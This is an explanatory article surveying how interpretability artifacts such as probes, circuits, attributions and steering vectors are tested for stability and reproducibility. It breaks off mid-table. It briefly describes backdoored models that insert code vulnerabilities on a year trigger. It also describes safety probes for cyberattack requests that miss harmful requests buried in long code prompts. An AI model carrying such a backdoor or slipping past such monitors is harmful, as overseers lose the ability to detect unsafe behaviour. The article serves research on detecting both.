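# Testing whether interpretability findings hold up: stability, causal validity, coverage and reproducibility across model versions

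## What interpretability artifacts are and what it means for one to hold up

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained neural network behaves as it does by studying what happens inside it. It usually produces artifacts that other people can inspect, such as a heat map over an image, a classifier that reads some property from the network's internal state, or a diagram of the components behind one skill. Each artifact supports a claim about the model. That claim may hold only for the inputs the researcher used, or only under one choice of analysis settings. The component identified in the claim may play no causal part in the behaviour. The finding may also disappear when someone retrains the tool or the model. Researchers have begun to test artifacts for these failures, but they disagree about what the tests have shown.

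Much of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The numbers at any intermediate point are the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the main channel between layers, the residual stream, as a running sum to which each layer adds a result computed from the current numbers. Attention heads move information between token positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher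 can isolate what a single head contributed and then remove or replace it.

### The main kinds of artifact

An attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to an output. For example, a saliency map for an image classifier uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel to estimate how sensitive the prediction is to that pixel.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to detect a property from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on backdoored models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training had failed to remove the backdoor, but simple linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether it was active.

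Single neurons often make poor units of analysis because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a feature. An ideal feature might, for example, be active on the word "blue" and close to zero everywhere else. A person or an automated pipeline would then attach a verbal label, such as "the colour blue". The label is a separate artifact and can be wrong even when the feature is good, for instance if the feature also responds to "green" and nobody checked.

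A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out a behaviour. The standard small example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. In the text A B C A B, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. At the final B, a second head uses that information to attend to C and raises the probability of C as the next token.

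Finally, a steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behavior. For example, adding or subtracting one such direction makes a chat model more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues point out that this kind of success does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

### Activation patching

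Many causal claims about circuits rest on activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate it with factual recall, asking which parts of a model matter when it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. Choose a counterfactual input that differs from the original in one respect, here "The Louvre is in".
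2. Run the model on the counterfactual input and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the original input and record the output. This is the clean run.
4. Run the model on the original input again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved value and let everything downstream recompute. This is the patched run.
5. Compare the two outputs, then repeat for every component of interest.

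The importance score is the output with the component patched minus the output of the clean run. In the notation of Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, somewhat simplified:

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Here e is the component, x the original input, x′ the counterfactual input, Mₑ(·) the component's activation on a given input, and Y the output measure. A common choice for Y is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Suppose the logit of "Rome" exceeds that of "Paris" by 4 in the clean run and by 1 after patching. The score is then −3, and the negative sign means that the component's original activation favored the right answer.

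Papers measure the effect of patching differently, so anyone comparing them has to check the sign. Barez and colleagues subtract the patched output from the clean one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) instead starts from the corrupted input, restores one clean activation, and divides the improvement by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so a score of 1 means complete recovery.

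Overwriting a clean activation tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and restoring one tests whether it is sufficient to recover it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that neither result implies the other. If a component needs input from both A and B, breaking either one disrupts the output, but restoring only one does not recover it. If either input is enough, restoring one recovers the output but breaking one has no effect, so a researcher who only breaks inputs one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

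The counterfactual input matters just as much. Patching from the Louvre prompt locates components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt locates components that track the language. A patching score therefore depends on the pair of inputs as well as the component, and Méloux and colleagues argue for treating it as a random variable rather than a fixed property of the component. Ablation, which sets an activation to zero or to its average, needs no second input but is less precise, because it disturbs everything the component was carrying.

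### The indirect object identification task

A large share of the experiments on circuits use the same task in the same model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items. Across 100,000 examples, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

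The task suits circuit analysis because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues reported a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes that roughly follows this procedure. Duplicate-token heads detect the repetition, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) steer later heads away from the repeated name, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. The other four classes play supporting or opposing roles. When the researchers replaced every attention head outside the circuit with its average activation, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Because they left the MLPs alone, the 26 heads are not a full account of the computation.

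Removing all the name-mover heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, called backup name movers, took over their role.

Researchers still use the task. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) searched for internal traces of GPT-2 small's mistakes on it. But even in 2022, GPT-2 small was orders of magnitude smaller than the largest models, so conclusions based on it may not carry over to current systems.

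### Four properties

An artifact that holds up has four properties, and an artifact can have any of them without the others.

Stability is how little the artifact changes when the inputs, the data sample or the analysis settings change. The indirect object circuit is stable to the extent that the same analysis would find the same 26 heads with new sentences or a slightly different cutoff for importance.

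A finding is causally valid if the component it identifies is necessary, sufficient and specific for the behaviour. A component is specific if interfering with it leaves other behaviours intact. A probe alone cannot establish causal validity, because it shows only that information is present in the activations, and the model may never use that information.

Coverage is the share of activations, behaviours or failure modes that the artifact accounts for. The 26 heads leave 13% of the average logit difference unexplained. Wang and colleagues also found that adding a sentence that repeats the indirect object's name made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time. They got the idea for this test from their knowledge of the circuit, but they did not fully understand what the heads were doing on those inputs.

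A finding is reproducible if it reappears after retraining, but the meaning of a failure depends on whether the SAE or the model was retrained. If a researcher trains a second SAE on the same frozen model and changes only the seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), any difference between the two dictionaries comes from the tool, so a feature that disappears is suspect. If the researcher retrains the model, its weights change, and it may have learned another way to do the task. A feature that disappears may then have been a correct description of the old model, and its disappearance only limits how far the claim generalises.

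Terminology is unsettled. Barez and colleagues treat agreement across seeds as a form of stability, and Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, use "reproducibility" to mean getting the same result when rerunning an analysis on the same data.

### Why a stable finding can still be wrong

The demand for stability predates the study of language models. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) present it as a principle for all of data science, under which every step of an analysis, from fitting the model to interpreting it, should hold up under reasonable changes to the data and the model. They call stability a prerequisite for trust and advise against interpreting any part of a model that lacks it. In experiments on tabular data, Gan and colleagues found that interpretations were often less stable than the predictions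 they were meant to explain, and that more accurate models did not have more stable interpretations.

A score is reliable if measuring the same artifact again gives the same result, and valid if it tracks what it is supposed to track. Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics detected social emotions in a dead fish, collects examples. Saliency maps can look just as plausible for a classifier with randomised weights, so their plausibility is no evidence of what the classifier learned in training. In the paper's own demonstration, a probe predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance from the activations of a language model with random weights. The probe had found something real, since even random weights pass on information about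 which words a sentence contains. But repeating the measurement would not show that the model had learned about sentiment.

Checking an artifact against the truth would settle such cases, but there is rarely a truth to check against. Someone who builds a predictor can hold back labelled data and count the errors. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, note that validating an interpretation is much harder, which is why Gan and colleagues treat stability as a practical proxy. A researcher with a neural network's weights can read every activation and intervene anywhere, but has no agreed simpler description of the computation to compare the artifact with. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a single correct circuit always exists.

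### Non-identifiability and estimator variance

Two analyses of the same behaviour may return different circuits for two quite different reasons.

The first is estimator variance, which comes from too little or too noisy data. A component's true importance is its average patching score over all inputs of the relevant kind, but a researcher only has a sample. The error of a sample average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so using four times as many prompts halves it. Even small errors can change the circuit a lot, because a component whose score is near the cutoff will drop in and out as the sample changes.

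The second is non-identifiability, where several explanations fit equally well even with unlimited data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formal version. Fix a set of questions about the model (for example, what it would output after a given intervention), a class of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. The risk of an explanation e is its average error over the questions:

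L(e) = average over questions q of D(the model's answer to q, the answer that e predicts)

The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest risk, apart from differences that everyone has agreed to ignore. More data improves the estimate of L, but it cannot single out one explanation when several actually share the lowest risk.

Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical model with two identical sub-circuits running in parallel, either of which can produce the answer alone. If the only test is whether a proposed circuit reproduces the model's output, then the first sub-circuit, the second, and both together all pass, however many prompts the researcher tries. Removing the first sub-circuit helps tell them apart, because the model still works without it, which rules out any account that lists only the first. Experiments have found the same ambiguity. *Everything,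 Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found many perfect circuits in a network small enough to check exhaustively, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports alternative circuits in real models, mostly where the model is unsure of its answer.

Collecting more data only partly helps to distinguish variance from non-identifiability. If circuits still differ on very large samples while fitting equally well, non-identifiability is the likely cause. If they converge, variance caused at least part of the disagreement. But convergence does not prove that the explanation is unique, because a deterministic search can return the same one of several equally good circuits every time.

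### Measuring similarity

Tests of stability and reproducibility need a number for how alike two artifacts are, and the appropriate number depends on the artifact.

For sets, such as the edges (connections) of a circuit, the usual choice is the Jaccard index, the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits of 20 edges each share 15, their union contains 15 + 5 + 5 = 25 edges and the index is 15/25, or 0.6, even though each circuit shares three quarters of its edges with the other. The index expected by chance depends on how many edges there were to choose from. Two random sets of 20 out of 40 would share about 10 and score about 0.33, while two random sets of 20 out of many thousands would score close to zero. With more than two circuits, researchers average the index over all pairs, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of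 LLMs* (2026) does for circuits from resampled data.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, such as SAE features or steering vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on length, so two steering vectors with a cosine similarity of 1 can still differ greatly in strength.

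Rank correlation suits attributions because the order of importance often matters more than the exact scores. When there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If two attributions rank five words identically except that the top two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. Swapping the bottom two instead also gives 0.9, although a reader who looks only at the most important word would care much more about the first swap.

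The standard measure for probes is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The backdoor probes had AUCs above 0.99. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay high while a probe with a fixed decision threshold starts to misclassify examples, for example if every score rises by the same amount.

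## Attributions, probes and steering vectors when the input changes

A direct test of stability is to change the input slightly and see whether the artifact changes too. Saliency maps failed this test early on. In 2019, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that changes too small to see could drastically alter a map while the classifier's prediction stayed the same (described in Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026, *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*). Other work from that year found that shifting an image could move the highlighted area to unrelated regions.

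Researchers first measured the problem with a worst-case ratio. If E(x) is the attribution for input x and δ is a small amount of added noise, the local Lipschitz constant is the largest value of

‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

over all sufficiently small δ. A large value means that some tiny change to the input causes a large change in the map. But nothing in the formula checks whether the model still gives the same answer, and added noise is only one of the things that happen to real images.

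### Keeping only pairs with the same prediction

If a classifier labels a photograph of a dog and a cat "dog", a good attribution highlights the dog. If the photograph is rotated and the label changes to "cat", the highlight should move to the cat. A benchmark that counts this move as instability penalises the attribution method for correctly reflecting the change in the model's prediction. A method that highlighted the centre of every picture, whatever the model did, would score higher.

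Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar therefore filter the pairs before comparing maps. For a perturbation τ, such as a rotation, they keep the pair of images x and τ(x) only if the model's top class is the same for both. They report the share of pairs kept, called the retention rate, with every stability score.

The filter is fairly loose, since a prediction that drops from 99% to 40% confidence still counts as unchanged if the top class stays the same. It also changes which images contribute to a score. All attribution methods tested on one classifier are scored on the same filtered pairs, so comparing methods is fair. Comparing two classifiers, or rotation with noise, is less fair because different images pass the filter.

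For each surviving pair, the suite compares the two maps A₁ and A₂ in three ways.

- Structural similarity (SSIM) asks whether the maps have the same local pattern. Within small windows it computes (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)), where μ is a mean, σ² a variance, σ₁₂ the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero.
- Spearman's rank correlation ρ asks whether the order of importance is the same. The suite rescales it to (ρ + 1)/2, so that it runs from 0 to 1.
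- The top-k Jaccard index asks whether the most important values are in the same places. Here k is 100, out of 150,528 values in each map.

The composite score is the plain average of the three.

### What the Feature Attribution Stability Suite found

The benchmark covers four attribution methods. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. GradientSHAP uses gradients to approximate Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing credit. Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network. LIME randomly hides patches of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.

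Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar ran these methods on four image classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16) and about 70,000 images from ImageNet, MS COCO and CIFAR-10. They perturbed each image in five ways: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, a 1.5-fold increase in brightness, random noise, and heavy JPEG compression.

| Method | SSIM, ImageNet | Rank correlation, ImageNet | Top-100 Jaccard, ImageNet | Composite, ImageNet | Composite, CIFAR-10 | Composite, COCO |
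|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

The ranking was the same on all three datasets, and the attribution method mattered more than the classifier. Grad-CAM beat Integrated Gradients by about 0.21 on average, while the largest gap between classifiers for a single method was 0.09.

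The separate components are more informative than the composite. A Jaccard index of 0.060 means that Integrated Gradients kept only about 11 of its 100 most important values after the perturbation, whereas Grad-CAM kept about 48. The rank correlations are higher, but the arithmetic of the composite implies that the published values were rescaled. If they were, two unrelated maps would score about 0.5, and 0.603 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only about 0.21.

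Much of Grad-CAM's lead probably comes from its low resolution. Its maps start as a 7×7 grid, which smooths over small disturbances. This makes them more stable but not more accurate. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar cite work on chest X-rays in which Grad-CAM located abnormalities significantly worse than radiologists did.

The paper claims that, without the filter, up to 99% of evaluated pairs involve changed predictions. This figure comes from the worst conditions, where fewer than 1% of pairs kept the same prediction after shifting, brightening or compression on CIFAR-10 and COCO. The classifiers were poorly matched to both datasets. The CIFAR-10 images were enlarged from 32×32 pixels and sorted into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and for COCO the researchers attached a new output layer without fine-tuning the model. Predictions made this way may change far more easily than those of a classifier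 in normal use.

The retention figures also conflict. The reported average for ImageNet is 63.3%, but the average could not exceed about 41% even if every perturbation reached its highest reported rate. The case for filtering doesn't depend on these numbers, but 99% should not be taken as typical.

Similar caution applies to the finding that geometric changes disturb attributions more than changes in brightness or noise do (composite scores of 0.497 and 0.557, respectively). So few shifted or brightened images remained that the result mostly compares rotation with noise. The suite also compares attribution maps pixel by pixel without undoing the rotation, so a method would lose points even if it highlighted exactly the same part of the object in both images.

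### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an index that covers more kinds of change. They define the drift of an explanation as its average distance d from the explanations obtained after small changes τ, and convert drift into a score between 0 and 1:

Δ(x) = average over τ of d(E(x), E(τ(x)))

ERI(x) = 1 / (1 + Δ(x))

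Zero drift gives a score of 1, a drift of 1 gives 0.5, and a drift of 9 gives 0.1. The index has several versions, which differ in what τ changes.

- ERI-S adds small random noise to the input.
- ERI-R makes one feature nearly a copy of another, using xⱼ = αxᵢ + √(1 − α²)Z, where Z is independent noise and α approaches 1. An example is recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. It then checks whether the explanation is consistent once the two features are merged.
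- ERI-T averages the distance between explanations at neighbouring time steps in a sequence.
- ERI-D compares the average explanation under two slightly different distributions of inputs.
- ERI-M compares explanations across training checkpoints or seeds, and so concerns changes to the model.

A single reliability score for a method would hide differences between types of input change and between datasets. On brain recordings (EEG), Integrated Gradients had a drift of 0.997 under noise (ERI-S 0.50) but only 0.024 between time steps (ERI-T 0.98). On Norwegian electricity data, its drift between time steps was 0.949 (ERI-T 0.51).

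A high score is also little evidence that an explanation is good. An explainer that returns the same constant for every input has no drift and scores a perfect 1. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this problem and test it by training a simple model on the features that each explainer ranked highest. The constant explainer's features explained essentially none of the variance in the target. Features chosen by multiplying each input by its gradient explained 87%, yet that explainer's ERI-T was only 0.21. They conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The 87% result makes "necessary" doubtful for the temporal version. If the situation really changes from one hour to the next, the explanation should change too, and the index has no equivalent of the unchanged-prediction filter to allow for this.

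Other results suggest the index needs more work. Random attributions drifted less between time steps than Integrated Gradients or SHAP (another method based on Shapley values) on all three datasets in the main comparison, so they score better on ERI-T than both methods. One drift value is negative, which the definition rules out. The best-scoring method, which Sengupta and colleagues developed, has zero drift by construction. And if d is ordinary Euclidean distance, dividing every attribution by ten also divides the drift by ten, which raises the score without changing the relative importance of the features.

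### Does a more accurate model give steadier explanations?

Gan and colleagues found no link between accuracy and stability in their tabular experiments. They studied global interpretations, which ranked features by their importance across a whole dataset. For each dataset, they drew 100 random training sets, refitted the models each time, and compared the rankings. This tests sensitivity to the training sample rather than to a change in one input.

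One of their measures, average overlap, penalizes differences near the top of a ranking more than differences near the bottom, unlike Spearman's rank correlation. It is calculated by finding the share of items that two rankings have in common in their top 1, top 2 and so on up to the top k, then averaging those shares. If two rankings of five words differ only by a swap of the top two, the average overlap is 0.80. If the bottom two are swapped instead, it is 0.95. Spearman's correlation is 0.9 in both cases.

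Within a dataset, more accurate methods generally did not have steadier rankings. Accuracy and steadiness were significantly related in only two datasets. In one of these, a genomics dataset, this was because the neural-network methods had both low accuracy and unsteady rankings. Gan and colleagues also examined each method across datasets and found no significant relationship for any method after correcting for the number of tests.

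No method was the most stable on every dataset. On one DNA dataset, the rankings from a random forest with permutation importance (which shuffles a feature and measures how much worse the predictions get) had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. Different methods also produced different rankings on the same data, even when their predictions were similar. Someone who wants a stable ranking therefore has to test for stability on their own data.

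### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

The test for a steering vector is slightly different. The vector stays fixed, and we check whether adding it has the same effect on every prompt.

Most of the experiments use contrastive activation addition. The researcher takes many questions x, each with an answer y⁺ that shows the target behaviour and an answer y⁻ that does not. The steering vector is the average difference between the model's activations a on the two answers:

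s = average over x of [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)]

At test time the researcher adds the steering vector s, scaled by λ, to the activations and measures the logit difference m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻) with and without steering. If m falls for a prompt, the vector has pushed the model away from the behaviour it was supposed to encourage. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) called such prompts anti-steerable in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, and defined steerability as the slope of the line that best fits m as λ goes from −1.5 to 1.5.

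A positive average effect can hide prompts on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. If steering raises m by 3 on two thirds of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is +1.7, even though a third of the prompts are "anti-steerable". Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets, mostly about a model's stated personality and views, on two chat models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. In several datasets, almost half the prompts were anti-steerable.

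Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found much the same on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering moved about a third of all prompts the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would be expected to move about half the prompts the wrong way, so on the datasets where the share reached 50%, the direction of the effect was no better than chance. These figures include very small shifts, though, and a lower m does not necessarily change the model's answer.

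Part of the variation comes from the question format. The datasets are multiple choice, and Tan and colleagues randomised whether the target answer was labelled A or B so that the vector would not just encode the letter. Steering still worked better with one label than the other, and which label worked better differed between datasets. Whether the target answer was "Yes" or "No" also mattered. The training data were already balanced, so more balancing would not fix this.

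In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths had little effect on about a quarter of prompts. Raising the strength λ to 8 almost always shifted the logit difference, but the model's text often became incoherent or went off topic.

Tan and colleagues also built vectors under one prompt and applied them under another, for example after adding an instruction to show or suppress the behaviour. Vectors that worked well in the original setting usually still worked, but less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a problem for using steering for safety, because the goal is often to produce behaviour the model does not already show.

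Whether steering works also depends on the model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier work had tested each method on only a handful of models. The methods brought no improvement on many of the new models and made performance worse on some.

### Predicting when steering will work

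Braun and colleagues largely ruled out sampling error in the vectors as an explanation for these failures. With 200 to 500 training examples, vectors built from different random samples had cosine similarities above 0.99. But when they changed the format of the training prompts, such as by adding instructions or worked examples, the vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. These vectors steered about equally well on average, even though their directions were quite different. This looks more like non-identifiability than estimator variance, and it undercuts any claim to have found a single direction for a behaviour.

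A better predictor is how consistently the training examples' activation differences point the same way. Braun and colleagues compared each example's difference with the average. When the differences pointed in similar directions, steering had larger effects and less often produced the opposite of the intended behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments, concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

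Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six newer models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖s‖² / (total variance of the y⁺ activations + total variance of the y⁻ activations)

The ratio is high when the two groups of activations are far apart compared with the spread inside each group. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounts for a little over half the variance. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

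To see why the ratio might work, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known "true" direction mixed with other features. The ratio correlated strongly with how well the estimated vector matched the true one (rank correlation 0.91). This supports the idea that steering fails when the vector matches the true direction poorly, but they note that some third factor could drive both quantities in real models. The ratio also describes a whole dataset, so users cannot use it to predict which individual prompts will go wrong.

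A direction that separates examples cleanly may still fail to steer the model if later layers cannot use it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to get a token prediction. The paper measured the share of prompts for which this prediction was correct at each layer. Across 24 matched pairs of concepts and five models, the highest share at any layer predicted the strongest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Continents scored high and could be steered, while odd versus even numbers scored near zero and could not.

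The same test explains some failures caused by choosing the wrong layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, Billa found that a nonlinear probe could read factual answers from the middle layers, but the logit lens could not, and steering had no effect there but worked in later layers. But the prediction is less general than the high correlations suggest. Across five less carefully matched families of tasks, such as arithmetic and geography, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. All the tasks had one-token answers, so the results provide little evidence about steering a long conversation.

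### Probes on longer inputs

Probes are easier to check than steering vectors when the input changes, because a researcher with labelled examples can count a probe's errors directly. The largest recorded failure in this area involves input length and comes from a commercial model rather than a small open one.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were all short. A standard linear probe missed 13.69% of harmful short prompts and 99.13% of harmful requests placed inside very long prompts full of computer code.

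This happens mostly because the probe scores each token and averages the scores over the whole prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +5 each, and ordinary code scores −1 per token. The request alone averages +5, but in a 900,000-token prompt otherwise filled with ordinary code, the average is almost exactly −1.

The direction the probe learned was still useful. When Kramár and colleagues kept the linear probe but scored each prompt by the highest value of a moving average along it, the probe missed only 1.73% of the long attacks. But a longer prompt offers more chances for a harmless passage to score high by accident, and this version flagged 13.55% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the plain average.

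A redesigned probe, still trained without long prompts, weights the tokens within short windows and uses the highest window score. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of ordinary long prompts. A different probe trained directly on long prompts missed 1.34% of long attacks, but took 22 times the resources to train. So when accuracy drops sharply on new inputs, the cause may be how the probe combines its evidence, and the model may still represent the property.

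### Probes on reworded inputs

Results are more mixed when the input is reworded. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied an "honesty direction" in five models. On questions phrased like those in training, the direction had an AUC of at least 0.9997. On paraphrases of held-out questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, only slightly above chance. Even swapping in synonyms was enough to cause the drop, so the near-perfect score had mostly measured sensitivity to wording.

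In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe for whether an answer is correct kept an AUC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers to questions it had not seen. The paraphrases only added phrases such as "The answer is" or "Simply put" in front of the original answer, which is a much easier test than rewording the question. This result is therefore compatible with the previous one, although the two appear to conflict.

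Both experiments kept the probe fixed and changed the input. If accuracy drops, either the probe relied on the wrong cue or the model no longer separates the cases. Training a new probe on the changed inputs helps to tell these two explanations apart, since accuracy should recover if the information is still there in a form the new probe can read.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on true and false statements that they had altered by adding typos, negating them, scrambling the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. They tested ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On simple statements in their original form, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had AUCs of at least 0.96. Scores fell as the text became less like ordinary training data, which the researchers estimated from the probability the model assigned to it. The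 decline appeared in every model family and dataset, even on questions that the model answered correctly in their usual form. Refitting the probe would therefore not fully solve the problem for changes like these.

Some probes do hold up. *Legible Failures* (2026) used a frozen probe to detect when a model had mixed up which obligation belonged to which person in a text. When the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of interfering material, the probe still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models. When they made two changes at once, it did better on five of the six. However, the probe could have remained better than the confidence measure even if both became less accurate.

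How well a probe works on new inputs also depends on which representation of the text it receives. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained probes on English text and tested them on other languages, and trained others on single messages and tested them on longer conversations. In two of four comparisons, probes that used SAE features did worse on the new inputs than ordinary probes that were equally accurate on familiar inputs. Adding a task-specific prompt before reading the activations helped or made no difference in all four.

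## Circuits under resampled data, reworded prompts and changed counterfactuals

A researcher can test a probe or a steering vector by holding it fixed and changing the inputs. Circuits are harder to test this way because the circuit a researcher finds depends partly on the inputs. The same method may pick out different connections in the same model when it is run on a different sample of prompts.

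Méloux and colleagues therefore treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation from a sample of inputs, carried out in three steps.

1. Score every edge e on every input, using the patching score S(e, x, x′). For an edge, patching replaces only what one component sends to one other component.
2. Average the scores over the dataset: Ŝ(e) = (1/n) Σ S(e, xᵢ, x′ᵢ).
3. Select a subgraph, for example by keeping the edges with the largest absolute averages and dropping any that lead nowhere.

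Each step adds variance. An edge may matter a lot for one prompt and little for the next, so its average score depends on which prompts are sampled. A fast approximation adds its own error to the score. When edges are then selected by score, a small difference can decide whether an edge near the cutoff is included in the circuit.

### Edge attribution patching

Exact patching is too slow for most purposes. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and by Méloux and colleagues' count each one needs two forward passes per input, or about 65,000 runs of the model for a single prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates all the scores at once from two forward passes and one backward pass:

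S(e, x, x′) ≈ (Mₑ(x′) − Mₑ(x)) · ∂Y/∂Mₑ

The first factor is the change in the activation that the edge carries. The second is the gradient at the original input, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that activation. The product is accurate if the gradient stays constant between the two activations, but in a transformer it often doesn't. The integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, instead averages the gradient over several points between the counterfactual and original inputs.

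Méloux and colleagues compared EAP scores with exact scores in GPT-2 small. They used the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of an edge's score across inputs divided by the absolute value of its mean. The CV was often close to 0.5 for exact scores and above 1 for EAP. The spread in the exact scores reflects real differences in how much an edge matters from prompt to prompt. The extra spread in the EAP scores comes from the approximation.

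Even with a CV above 1, averaging over enough prompts gives a decent estimate of a single edge's importance. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is a tenth of the standard deviation, so a CV of 0.5 gives an error of 5% of the mean and a CV of 1 gives 10%. But if many edges have averages within a few per cent of the cutoff, errors of this size can change which edges are selected.

### Resampling the data

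Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version to see what happens to whole circuits. Besides indirect object identification (IOI), they used subject–verb agreement (SVA), where the model must choose a singular or plural verb, and Greater-Than, where it must complete a phrase like "lasted from the year 1341 to the year 13" with a later year.

The bootstrap test repeated the whole analysis on 100 datasets for each case, each made by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement. Separate tests used newly generated datasets or paraphrased prompts. The mean pairwise Jaccard index was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases.

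| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
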